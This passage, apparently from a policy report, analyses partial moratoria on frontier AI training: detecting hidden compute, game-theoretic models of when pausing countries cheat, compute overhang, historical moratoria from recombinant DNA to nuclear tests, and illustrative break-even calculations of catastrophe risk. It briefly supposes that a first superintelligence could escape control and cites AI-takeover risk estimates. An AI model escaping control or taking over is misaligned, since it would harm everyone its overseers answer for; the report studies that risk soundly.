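How much a small hidden site matters depends on the compute needed to train a dangerous model. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, 1,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days but would need more than 30 years for one of 10²⁷. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations, missing such a site does little harm, but if better methods reduce that to 10²⁴, the site could undermine the agreement.

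For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though a million chips in one place would be very hard to hide.

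Records of chips will be harder to reconstruct as more people buy them. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, whether or not they ever want a moratorium, and encourage small users to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying their own.

### How much detection is enough

A country may obey a moratorium even if inspectors would probably miss a violation. Gan shows this with a model of two countries that have agreed to pause. Each can keep the agreement or secretly restart its capability research. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts too, and they race.

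| Outcome for a country | Value |
| --- | --- |
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

Gan chose the inputs behind these values for illustration. Survival alone is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2. Keeping the agreement is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

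Let p be the chance that the other country discovers cheating in time. Cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average, which falls to 2.5 when p is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. At that level of detection, a country gains nothing on average by cheating, although it would still succeed 68% of the time.

Inspectors must also find the cheat while the other country can still respond. Let w be the length of this response window in months, and let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a cheat, in findings per month. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies

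ξ / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) / η

On the left, ξ measures the temptation to cheat. It is the natural logarithm of (T − R) / (C − R), where T is the value of cheating successfully, C of keeping the agreement and R of racing. In the example it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. On the right, η is what each country pays per unit of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27. So monitoring must be strong enough to deter cheating, but it can't cost a country more than the country gains from cooperating. If the countries differ, the one that is harder to deter sets the minimum, and the one willing to pay less sets the maximum.

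If the follower would need 12 months to catch up, deterring it requires inspectors who would uncover a secret programme at a rate of at least 0.383 / 12, or 0.032 a month. At that minimum rate, detection would take 31 months on average. The highest rate that either country would pay for is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 a month, so there is some room for an agreement.

This level of monitoring deters a government that knows the odds and weighs them as the model assumes. It gives much less protection against a government that misjudges the odds or fails to notice what one of its own companies is doing. Even at 0.056 findings a month, cheating would succeed about half the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries in the example would pay for.

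Deterrence also depends on the other country being willing to restart. In the example it is willing, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But a government that thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe might prefer to let its rival go ahead. Gan also tries the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With those risks, the leader's threat to restart is not believable at first, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, and an agreement can hold until month 10.4.

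The governments most afraid of AI may therefore need a penalty other than restarting their own research. Sanctions and sabotage, both of which MIRI's draft allows, don't require a country to run the risk it is trying to avoid.

### The agreement clock

The response window shrinks during a pause, even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and covers the same distance sooner. The table shows how this affects an agreement between a leader and a follower that is six months behind:

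| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Would both countries pay for that? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation fails after month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the necessary monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Tests of the two countries' declared models would not reveal the approaching failure, because the capability gap stays the same throughout. Inspectors would also have to detect cheating sooner as the pause continues. Ten months is soon enough at the start, but a follower that began cheating a year into the pause would have overtaken the leader by then.

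Other assumptions move the date a good deal:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

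Shared safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement safer, and therefore more valuable, without helping a country that breaks it.

The 12-month starting point may be too high. Parrack's estimate of Chinese compute implied a catch-up time of about seven months, barely above the 6.9 months this agreement needs at Gan's monitoring cost, so the agreement would fail almost as soon as it began. Cheaper monitoring could prevent this, since halving the cost reduces the catch-up time needed to about 3.4 months.

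All these dates depend on invented values for what governments want. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive in itself, although the leader could restart later with more compute and still finish the takeoff period first. It leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, and repeated dealings between the countries, which often make cooperation easier. The finding that catch-up time shrinks depends on fewer assumptions, since it holds whenever a potential cheater's compute keeps growing.

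Negotiators could plan for this by ending the pause before the response window gets too short, or by limiting the growth of compute. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. In practice, better research methods would continue to shorten it, though more slowly.

### Whether progress leaps when the limits lift

Growing compute also causes the overhang that worried the EleutherAI researcher, a store of unused chips that developers can put to work when a halt ends. Gan's equations give a rough idea of how large the jump could be. The figures below are for a developer that halts at the start of the takeoff period, while its compute keeps doubling every six months, and then returns to full speed:

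| Length of halt | Length of takeoff period afterwards | Delay to the end of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year halt therefore delays the most dangerous systems by only about five months. Society also has less time to adjust to each new generation of models. A developer could avoid the jump by giving most of the extra compute to safety research, as in the "learn, then replay" plan, but a law that simply expired would not require this.

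These figures assume that a developer loses nothing by stopping. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, questions this. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. New models also bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and help with research. A company that had stopped for two years would have missed much of this, so it probably couldn't jump straight to where it would otherwise have been.

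How well developers can catch up after a moratorium also affects how much of its lead a leader loses by pausing. If developers quickly return to the old trend, capabilities jump sharply, but a leader that paused soon regains most of its lead. If they resume where they left off, there is no jump, but the leader's lead shrinks by the full length of the pause. Critics of a moratorium often warn of both the jump and the lost lead, but the larger the jump they expect, the less of its lead they should expect the leader to lose.

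The history of other technologies shows little sign of such jumps. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause that had an outside cause and was followed by rapid catching up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and in the meantime engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 someone put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose very fast for two years. It had not quite returned to the old trend when progress stopped again.

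Heninger suggests three reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the people who won it are still there when it is due to end. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields. A ban on AI progress would also reduce demand for AI chips, so chips would improve more slowly. A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may be different because its main bottleneck could be compute, which will get cheaper even if frontier AI pauses.

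Heninger's reasons are more convincing for a long ban than a short one. Few researchers would change careers because of a six-month halt, and chips already on order would still arrive. Demand for chips might also persist during a long halt if companies could keep serving customers, as the AI Futures Project's stopgap would allow. A jump is therefore most likely after a long halt that restricts only the development of new models and then ends suddenly.

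A moratorium could end suddenly if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a new government repeals it. AI Impacts suggests a gradually rising ceiling on training, or a switch to safety tests for each large run, so that developers can't use all their new compute at once.

### Capping chips as well

A cap on chip production would deal with the jump more directly. If compute stopped growing during the year-long halt and then grew as before, takeoff would still last 18 months after the restart, so the halt would delay the end of takeoff by the full 12 months instead of five. If compute grew half as fast during the halt, the delay would be about eight months.

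The same cap would slow the agreement clock and leave fewer new chips to hide. It should also be easier to enforce than most rules on training, because few companies can make advanced chips. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a cap, and one of those is MIRI's draft.

A cap would leave customers with fewer AI services and safety researchers with less compute. "Learn, then replay" in particular works only if compute keeps growing. A government would have to decide whether the extra chips' benefit to safety research justified the risk that developers would later use them to race.

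Training methods would also keep improving during a moratorium. Suppose compute doubles every six months and researchers cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After a one-year halt, a developer could train as if it had 12 times as much compute as before. If a cap on chips kept compute constant, the factor would be three. Preventing that remaining gain would mean restricting research, as MIRI proposes, and it is difficult to check what people are working on.

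### If some developers never stopped

When a moratorium has gaps, the size of the jump when it ends depends on the strength of the developers it doesn't cover. In Gan's example of a three-year halt, the leader spends about two years behind a weak follower but still finishes first. By the end of the halt, the follower has reached only the point the leader would have reached in about ten months at full speed. The leader overtakes it within about two months of restarting, so the jump is nearly as large as if everyone had stopped.

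If the unbound developer is instead an American company as strong as the leader, the most advanced AI keeps improving at almost its usual pace, which leaves little room for a sudden jump in capability when the moratorium ends. But the moratorium has hardly delayed dangerous AI, and the companies that obeyed it restart behind their rival. They can copy what it has done, and they have a strong reason to hurry.

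As the EleutherAI researcher warned, gaps also make a sudden end to the moratorium more likely. AI Impacts mentions a "Sputnik moment", in which a foreign breakthrough frightens a government into dropping its limits. The companies under the moratorium would then resume training, believing they were losing a race. A government could decide in advance how fast its companies may speed up if a rival overtakes them, and which safety rules would still apply.

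## What happened to earlier moratoria that were only partly kept

Scientists and governments have imposed moratoria on dangerous research before, and in several cases someone continued the work. These cases can help test the fear that whoever continues will take the lead. However, there are few of them, and the sample is skewed because it excludes violations that stayed secret.

### Recombinant DNA

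In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was preparing to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's student Janet Mertz planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz gave up the experiment, and that winter Berg suspended this line of work.

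When Berg's group stopped, nobody else had agreed to do so (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg's student Mertz kept working on ways to join DNA outside living cells, and in November 1972 she and a colleague published a much simpler method. By March 1973, Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had used it to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria. Later that year they copied frog DNA the same way with another of Berg's students, who did not tell Berg until they had finished. Within two years of stopping, Berg's group had lost its lead to people using the method it had published.

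Whether the new leaders were more reckless is less clear. Their bacteria contained no tumour virus DNA, but did carry antibiotic resistance genes, which worried other biologists.

That worry led to a much wider halt. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. Other recombinant experiments could continue. Cohen and Boyer both signed the committee's letter. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that everyone observed the moratorium. He is hardly a neutral source, since he organised it, but a history by the National Library of Medicine also reports full compliance.

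The pause lasted seven months. Working groups used the time to rate the hazards of different experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the meeting as rushed and quarrelsome, and reports that one of the three groups arrived without having written its report. But the biologists also worked on the promising safety idea of using weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning they voted to resume work under rules.

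The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted those rules at once and issued formal guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. They had to do the most dangerous work in "P4" laboratories, with airlocks and showers at the exit.

Berg says that hundreds of millions of experiments have since caused no documented harm to public health. The danger was probably small from the start. The case therefore shows that scientists can keep a short pause, but we can learn little from it about how much risk the pause removed.

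### The race for insulin

The 1976 guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money. Private companies did not have to follow them, although Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) say in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that they did so voluntarily. By then several groups were racing to make insulin in bacteria, which promised scientific credit and a large market.

From January to early March 1977, a researcher at UCSF broke NIH rules by copying the rat insulin gene with a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Members of the laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the results and only later destroyed them. The breach came to light through rumours, which the university investigated. According to Yi, an observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory during this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

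Genentech, a company that Boyer had co-founded, won the race without breaking any rules. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, because unknown and possibly dangerous DNA might come along with it. Genentech's partners instead built an insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and had bacteria producing insulin by September 1978. Yi argues that without the Asilomar rules, somebody else might have won.

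Genentech used a gap in the rules to beat competitors who were bound by them, but its method was safer than theirs because the people who built its DNA knew exactly what it contained. NIH had defined the danger precisely enough that a company could escape the rule only by avoiding the danger. A compute threshold for AI is worse in this respect because a developer can stay below it and still build a dangerous model.

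Commercial interests had already appeared during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, four months after both men had signed Berg's letter. The historian Matthew Cobb thinks that if this had become known before or during the Asilomar meeting, the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. He also says that the news horrified Berg (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Mertz, who had stopped her experiments, got no share of the patent, while Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

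### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting left military uses of the new technology off the agenda. One of them, David Baltimore, later said they had believed, "somewhat naively", that everyone was keeping to a treaty against biological weapons (quoted in Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*).

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a large new weapons programme based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas (2016) reconstructs this decision in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, mostly from the accounts of scientists who worked in the programme, because the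 official documents are still secret.

The older Soviet programme had achieved so little by the late 1960s that, according to one of its scientists, military commanders considered closing it. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades. A few ambitious scientists, who knew from Western journals what was possible, saw a chance to fix this with military money. The biochemist Aleksandr Baev, who helped set up an early Soviet laboratory for the genetics of microorganisms, recalled that the work of Berg, Cohen and Boyer had opened the new era for him.

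Fredrickson lists Baev and four other Soviet scientists as participants at Asilomar. Cobb says members of this delegation were involved in the weapons programme. At the close of the meeting, a Soviet spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, plus five military sites, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts that American intelligence agencies suspected the real cause but learned the full scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty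 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Soviet Union completely succeeded in evading the Biological Weapons Convention. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) judged that the Soviet programme's capabilities far exceeded those of any other known programme. What the Soviet Union gained from them is much less clear. Imperiale and Casadevall note that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the 50 years since the convention came into force. The United States could also have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, so giving up biological ones did not leave it defenceless.

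The case is also relevant to the AI Futures Project's hope that an American halt would show China that the United States is serious. Nixon's halt was public and real, and it helped to produce a treaty, but Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped. They appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same, according to a history of the programme described in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret US programme. The treaty provided for no inspections that could have corrected the mistake.

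### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty or inspectors, and they spent much of the time arguing about how to detect secret tests. The United States began a detection research programme that later produced better earthquake sensors and monitoring satellites.

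France had not agreed to stop testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. The tests made France a nuclear power, but it stayed far behind the three countries that had stopped. The tests also weakened the moratorium, since Soviet officials could complain that a member of NATO was still improving its weapons.

In 1960 and 1961, during a moratorium on nuclear weapons tests, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran about 35 experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, mainly to check that warheads could not go off by accident. The US government decided that these did not count as weapons tests.

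At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. By early November it had set off more than 50 explosions, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. Soviet scientists must have been preparing for months while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States tested underground within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere.

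Preparing in secret gave the Soviet Union several months to learn about very large bombs while the United States could not. It still did not take the lead, since both countries had developed hydrogen bombs years earlier and the United States had several times as many warheads.

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests had collapsed by 1962, when more tests took place than in any other year. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* nonetheless counts the 1958 moratorium among those that became lasting bans.

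### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked privately funded researchers to stop as well but could not make them. The pause at first covered 21 projects, and NIH later allowed ten of them to continue.

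Over the next three years, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and designed a review procedure for future projects. They lifted the pause in December 2017. The pause had also affected some laboratories abroad, because they too depended on American grants.

Other foreign work continued, including experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, published in 2017, that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH had helped fund the research and had decided that the pause did not cover it, a decision that critics still dispute. No laboratory outside the pause seems to have gained a lasting scientific lead from it.

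The effect on safety is harder to judge. Some American intelligence agencies think the COVID-19 pandemic probably began with a laboratory accident, while Cobb calls it a mistake to blame gain-of-function research. If such research did cause the pandemic, gaps in oversight did enormous harm without giving anyone a competitive advantage.

### Heritable gene editing

Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The statement was not binding, and Chinese guidelines prohibited the practice but carried no serious penalty.

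In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a published gene-editing method, and had worked largely in secret, though he had confided in several American scientists. His data showed that the edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. Scientists around the world condemned him, no journal published the work, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made such experiments a crime, and no wave of similar experiments followed in the next few years.

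He expected fame and misjudged how others would react. The threat of punishment does not stop someone who expects praise, but it can discourage the next person.

Three-person IVF, a related technique that combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from a donor's egg, has spread further. The United States prohibits it, but clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients, according to Emma McDonald Kennedy's (2026) summary of an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. Unlike He Jiankui, these clinics have paying customers and governments that do not intervene.

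### How closely AI resembles these cases

The cases differ in how easily others could notice a violation, how much anyone could gain by going first, and what those who continued could learn from those who stopped.

| Case | How violations came to light | Reward for going first | What those who carried on learned from those who stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Rumours and a university inquiry | Patents, scientific credit and a drug market | Published laboratory methods |
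| Soviet biological weapons | An accident, then defectors | A secret arsenal of doubtful use | Published civilian genetics |
| Nuclear tests | The Soviet Union announced them, and large explosions are hard to hide | Better weapons for countries that already had bombs | Little during the halt |
| Gain-of-function research | Work outside the pause was legal, and much of it was published | Scientific credit | Published methods |
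| Heritable gene editing | The births became public | Expected fame, followed by prison | Published methods |

The largest training runs are somewhat like atmospheric nuclear tests in that they are hard to hide, because they need such large equipment. But a nuclear explosion is itself the banned act, while a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a banned model or serving customers. In this respect AI is closer to the Soviet Union's biological weapons work, which it hid in institutes that also did civilian work. This similarity will increase as better training methods make dangerous runs smaller.

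An AI moratorium would be easier to monitor than the ban on biological weapons in one respect. AI developers need advanced chips, which governments can track, whereas a weapons laboratory can use ordinary biological equipment. But cheating would have to be discovered much sooner. Seventeen years passed between the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention and the first senior defection from the Soviet program, and the United States could tolerate not knowing about the violations for that long. A leader in AI that a rival could overtake in seven to 12 months would have to discover cheating within that time.

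AI's commercial rewards most resemble those of the race for insulin. Berg doubts that another meeting like Asilomar would succeed where economic self-interest is strong, and AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1975 had. Gain-of-function research is a poor guide to how these companies would behave because, according to Cobb, it has no commercial implications. Companies in the insulin race looked for loopholes in the rules much more than they openly broke them, which suggests that the wording of an AI moratorium would matter a great deal.

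The winner in each of these cases could not stop others from catching up. Genentech's competitors could still make other drugs, and the United States remained secure after the Soviet tests of 1961. These mild outcomes offer little reassurance if the first superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance or escape control. They are more reassuring to someone who expects several countries to reach similar systems within months of one another.

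Those who carried on usually learned from those who stopped. Cohen and Boyer overtook Berg with a method from his laboratory, and Soviet weapons scientists relied on research that American biologists kept publishing after Nixon's halt. The science behind the dangerous work continued even where the work itself stopped. Similarly, if AI companies stopped large training runs but kept publishing better training methods, developers not bound by the moratorium would keep learning from them.

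AI differs from biology in ways that favour the leader. Biologists could repeat a published experiment with equipment they already had, but an AI developer who reads about a better method still needs the chips to use it. A halt would also mean that followers had no newer models to copy, though they could still steal existing ones.

Safety practices spread as well. Companies voluntarily followed NIH's rules, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a European advisory committee that worked on guidelines from 1975 to 1980. Scheffler (2025) finds that local disputes over recombinant DNA around Boston ultimately helped the biotechnology industry operate there. Biologists and companies had good reason to accept such rules because following them let the work go ahead. An AI developer outside a moratorium is already allowed to continue, so it would probably adopt only the safety methods that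 take little time.

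## Weighing the effects together

A partly enforced moratorium lowers total risk if the safety it adds to careful developers' systems outweighs the danger of a less careful developer finishing first. A simple calculation can include both effects, but nearly all of its inputs are judgments.

### The break-even chance

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a careful developer is so far ahead that it would certainly build the first very powerful AI. Its system would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe without a delay and a 20% risk after a year of safety work. A less careful developer's system would carry a 60% risk. A one-year moratorium binds only the careful developer and gives the other one a chance q of finishing first. The total risk is then 20% × (1 − q) + 60% × q, which equals the original 30% when

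q = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 25%

If the less careful developer's chance stays below 25%, the moratorium reduces the risk. The top of the fraction is the safety gained in the year, and the bottom is how much more dangerous it is for the less careful developer to finish first. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25% |
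| The careful developer's risk without delay is 40% | 50% |
| The year of safety work cuts its risk to 10% | 40% |
| The year of safety work cuts its risk only to 25% | 14% |
| The less careful developer's risk is 40% | 50% |
| The less careful developer's risk is 90% | 14% |

The less careful developer may also change its behaviour. If it uses some of the safety research that the others publish and its risk falls to 50%, the break-even chance rises to 33%. If it races harder and its risk rises to 70%, the break-even chance falls to 20%.

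Nobody knows how much difference care makes. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most demanding plan and 75% when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The example's 20% and 60% fall within that range, but Greenblatt's figures are also judgments.

Multiplying all three risks by the same number leaves the break-even chance unchanged. Someone who puts them at 3%, 2% and 6% also gets 25%. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree about a moratorium, as long as they agree on the proportions by which a year of safety work lowers the risk and the less careful developer raises it.

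The less careful developer usually has some chance of finishing first even without a moratorium. If that chance is 20%, the total risk starts at 36%, and the moratorium breaks even when it raises the chance by 20 percentage points, to 40%, compared with a rise of 25 points in the original example. If the chance starts at 50%, the moratorium breaks even at a rise of only 12.5 points. Extra safety work helps only if the careful developer still finishes first, so a leader who is barely ahead gains less by stopping.

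In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause by a strong leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. If the technology is moderately uncertain, the chance rises only to 19%. With the risks in the example, a rise to 33% leaves the total risk almost unchanged, also at 33%, while a rise to 19% lowers it to 28%.

The comparison so far counts only catastrophes. A government that also cares who wins will accept a smaller shift. On Roussel and colleagues' scale, winning safely is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. The original break-even chance falls from 25% to 17% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, but only to 23% if a catastrophe is ten times as bad. Concern about Chinese dominance therefore makes a partial moratorium less attractive, but only slightly for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than losing the race.

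### When the follower keeps racing

Real developers finish gradually, and a follower can be dangerous before it overtakes anyone. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* accounts for this by modelling a leading country and a follower month by month. The follower starts six months behind, trains at full speed whatever the leader does, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It gains safety knowledge at half the leader's usual rate, which makes it the less careful of the two. A catastrophe caused by either country's AI counts as one for both. The model assumes all danger ends when one country completes the takeoff period.

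Gan starts with a 75% risk from the leader's AI alone, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's example. If both countries race, the total risk is 80%. If the leader pauses for a year at the start of takeoff and moves the freed compute into safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If the follower also pauses for the year, it falls to 27%, so the follower's refusal to join a one-year pause adds only about two percentage points of risk.

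An agreement is worth more because the pause can last longer than the 12 months the follower needs to catch up. If two countries paused together, a 24-month pause would cut the risk to 7% and a 36-month pause would cut it to about 2%. In Gan's main example, however, a voluntary agreement stops working after about 19 months.

Other rules on the leader give very different results:

| What the leader does while the follower races | Total risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
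| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with freed compute going to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Follows compute floors that leave 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Moves compute from customers to safety, without slowing down | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Follows compute floors that leave 0.85% for capabilities | 67% | 4% | 64% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all compute going to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
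| Uses only older models for AI research (a waiting period) | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

(The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Moving compute from customers to safety research removes 23 points of risk without giving up any of the lead. The pause removes another 28.

In this model, a one-year pause by the leader slightly reduces the danger from the follower, whereas critics of partial moratoria expect a pause to increase it. The follower has caught up by the end of the year, but both countries are still at the bottom of the capability range, where systems are least dangerous. The leader then restarts with four times its original compute and pulls ahead, because the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's.

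The critics' fear does come true if the leader slows down too much. With only 0.85% of its compute in capability research, the leader takes 47 months to finish. Its own AI then causes little of the danger, but the follower spends years building dangerous systems while nearly level with the leader. The common rule that would be best for three American companies if they had no foreign rival leaves even less for capability research, 0.06%, and the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. If the leader keeps its usual 5% of compute for safety, the best constant share for capability research is 2.5%, which leaves a total risk of 57%. The compute floors in the table have a lower total risk mainly because their safety share is higher.

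The 29% also depends on the follower being weak. Parrack's estimate of Chinese compute implied that China could catch up in about seven months. A leader unwilling to be overtaken could then pause for only that long. By Gan's formula for safety knowledge, that would leave about 27% of the later hazard, compared with 11% after a full year. The follower would also stay closer to the leader after the restart. The pause would probably do less good than the table shows.

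Measures that slow the follower allow the leader to pause for longer and reduce the total risk. If better security halved the rate at which methods and models reach the follower, the leader could pause for about 15 months and the total risk would fall to 18%. If chip controls slowed the follower's own research by a quarter, the leader could pause for about 13.5 months and the total risk would be 24%.

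### Slowing early or late

The risk ceiling and the waiting period both look helpful when Gan leaves out the follower, but when a follower is racing, both make the total risk higher than if the leader had raced.

The difference comes from when each rule slows the leader. Under Gan's equations, the follower in a full-speed race has covered only a little over a third of the capability range when the leader finishes. About 85% of the danger in a full-speed takeoff lies above that point, so the follower hardly has time to build its most dangerous systems before the race ends.

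A risk ceiling and a waiting period both slow the leader most near the top of the range. The follower keeps copying from the leader, which is by then very advanced, and can almost catch up. Two countries then spend months running and training highly dangerous systems, and one of them has done much less safety research.

Under the risk ceiling, the leader never loses its lead, although the follower comes within six weeks of catching up. Under the one-year pause, the lead briefly disappears. Yet the risk is 29% under the pause and 97% under the ceiling. A government that judged a policy only by whether it kept the country ahead would prefer the ceiling. It should pay more attention to how long the follower spends at dangerous levels of capability.

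Lifland and colleagues prefer a risk ceiling partly because it gains time late in takeoff, when AI systems can do more of the safety work. Gan's main results leave out that advantage, as well as the withdrawn models and safer designs that a ceiling would encourage. The 97% figure is therefore probably too high for a well-run ceiling.

A better ceiling would still give the follower time to catch up. Lifland and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that if developers have weak protection against theft and distillation, it may be better to spend the extra time at lower levels of capability, where rivals have less to take. American companies cannot yet keep foreign governments out of their systems. Until their security improves, this is a strong reason not to rely on slowing down late.

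There are also political reasons to start early. Lifland and colleagues warn that a government planning to slow down later might change its mind, or might not agree that AI was dangerous until it had passed even more dangerous milestones. Starting early also sets a precedent and gives officials practice. But a halt before AI can automate software engineering mostly delays the start of takeoff, and does less to lengthen takeoff itself. If most of the danger comes during takeoff, some of the time gained may be little use.

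A pause can count as early even if it starts fairly late on the calendar, as long as it starts before the most dangerous systems exist. In Gan's results for a slower takeoff, which would last 36 months at full speed, a race carries an 87% risk, and the leader does best to begin its pause in about month 15. By then it would have covered only about 8% of the capability range. The pause also does less good than in a faster takeoff, leaving a risk of 49%.

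### If finishing first does not end the danger

These results assume that all danger ends when the first country completes takeoff. For that to be true, the first country's finished AI must be safe from then on, and the other country's unfinished AI must stop being dangerous. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan suggests that the first condition could be met if an AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. Gan suggests that the winner might meet the second through a "defensive intervention", but says plainly that this is an assumption and not a result.

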